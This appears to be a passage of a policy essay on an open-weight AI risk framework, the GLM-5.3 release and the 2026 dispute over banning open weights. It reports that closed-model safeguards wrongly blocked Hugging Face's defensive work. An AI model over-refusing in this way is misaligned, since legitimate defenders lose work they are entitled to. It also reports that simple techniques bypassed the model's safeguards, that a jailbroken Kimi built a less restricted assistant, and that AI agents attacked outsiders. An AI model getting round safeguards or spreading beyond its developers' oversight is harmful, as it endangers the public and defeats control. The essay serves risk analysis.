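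Later tests suggest that the safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and can add protections around Claude that a downloaded model lacks. Still, the comparison reflects what an attacker gets from each company. The paper also cites CAISI's finding of 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

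If simple prompts can defeat the safeguards, the decision to publish the weights has to rest on what the model can do without them. Under the framework, full release belongs in the green zone, so the risk from GLM-5.3 without safeguards would have to be broadly acceptable. Concordia AI and Z.ai don't say which zone the model was in. They might have considered it yellow and relied on a staged release, but staging protects people only until the last stage. After that, the only benefit left is whatever the developer and defenders fixed during the earlier stages.

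Z.ai kept one form of control. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that the licence requires a Z.ai security review for some companies that sell access to the model and exceed a revenue limit. This could restrain a large hosting company, but a criminal with a private copy can ignore it. Axios reports that Z.ai admitted it would have no control over how people modify or use the published model.

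### Objections to the framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sets no computing budget for tampering tests, no size for the safety margin and no minimum period for a staged release. This makes it hard to enforce or even to apply consistently, because two developers could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the guidance. Fixed numbers would go out of date, as Anthropic found with its own policy, but the framework could have recommended that developers set their own numbers before testing and publish them, much as METR advised OpenAI to do.

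Concordia AI and Z.ai also claim that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour. But such tests produce only *s*, a lower bound on the worst case *w*. If a red line is at 60 and the best fine-tuned copy scores 55, someone who treats 55 as an upper bound will conclude that the model will not cross the line, but a better-funded team might reach 65. Elsewhere, the document warns that estimates of remaining risk are more uncertain for open models, which is a good reason to leave a margin above 55.

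The risk analysis deliberately omits loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The authors promise to add it if such evidence appears. But waiting for evidence is risky because a release can't be reversed. A company that finds its own agents attacking outsiders, as OpenAI did in July 2026, can shut them down, but nobody can shut down every copy of an open model.

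CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* offers a little evidence on this. Mindgard, an AI security company, jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, and the jailbroken model then created an assistant with even fewer restrictions. A Mindgard researcher suggested that such an agent could in theory create a swarm of others, and that with open weights this could happen without the developer knowing. One jailbreak is far from proof that people would lose control of the model. But the framework already adopts Framework 2.0's red lines for loss of control and lists misalignment as a source of threats, so leaving it out of the analysis is inconsistent.

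Z.ai has an obvious conflict of interest as a co-author. Three of the eight named contributors work there, and the main example of good practice is Z.ai's own release. But a developer knows which tests are practical, and several of the recommendations would make Z.ai's future releases harder. Z.ai could answer some of the criticism by publishing tampering results for its next model.

### The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

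In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces an industry campaign to defend open weights to Kimi K3, which had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to PPC Land, 77 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter on 24 July against prohibiting open weights.

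They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", CBS News reports, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face had just needed such a model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. It used GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it. Concordia AI and Z.ai list other benefits of open weights, such as outside scrutiny, research that requires access to the weights, private offline use, and less concentration of power in a few companies and countries.

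Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He supports mandatory safety testing for all capable models, open or closed, according to Quartz (2026). He also thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. Anthropic sells closed models, so strict rules for open ones could benefit it commercially.

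Amodei and the signatories therefore both oppose a ban. They differ more over how to treat a capable model that becomes dangerous once someone removes its safeguards. Many open models could pass a mandatory test that covered only the model as released. But if the test included tampering, as Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend, some developers might have to keep their weights private even without a law against open weights.

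The defensive benefits are disputed too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has the staff to run a large model during an attack and most hospitals do not.

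Comparing each model only with its predecessors can also hide how fast the risk is growing. On ExploitBench, the score was 24.4% for GLM-5.2 in June, 32.2% for Kimi K3 in July and 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August. Kimi K3 scored only about 8 points higher than a model people could already download, and a new model that matched GLM-5.3 today would add nothing. Yet from the first of these releases to the third, the score rose 30 points in about ten weeks.

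Concordia AI and Z.ai recognise this problem and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. They don't propose a starting date for measuring the trend, and each developer would do its own review even though no single developer caused the total increase. Anthropic's method of comparing new models with the world of 2023 would at least keep the baseline fixed. A regulator that required safety tests for open models would also have to choose a baseline date.
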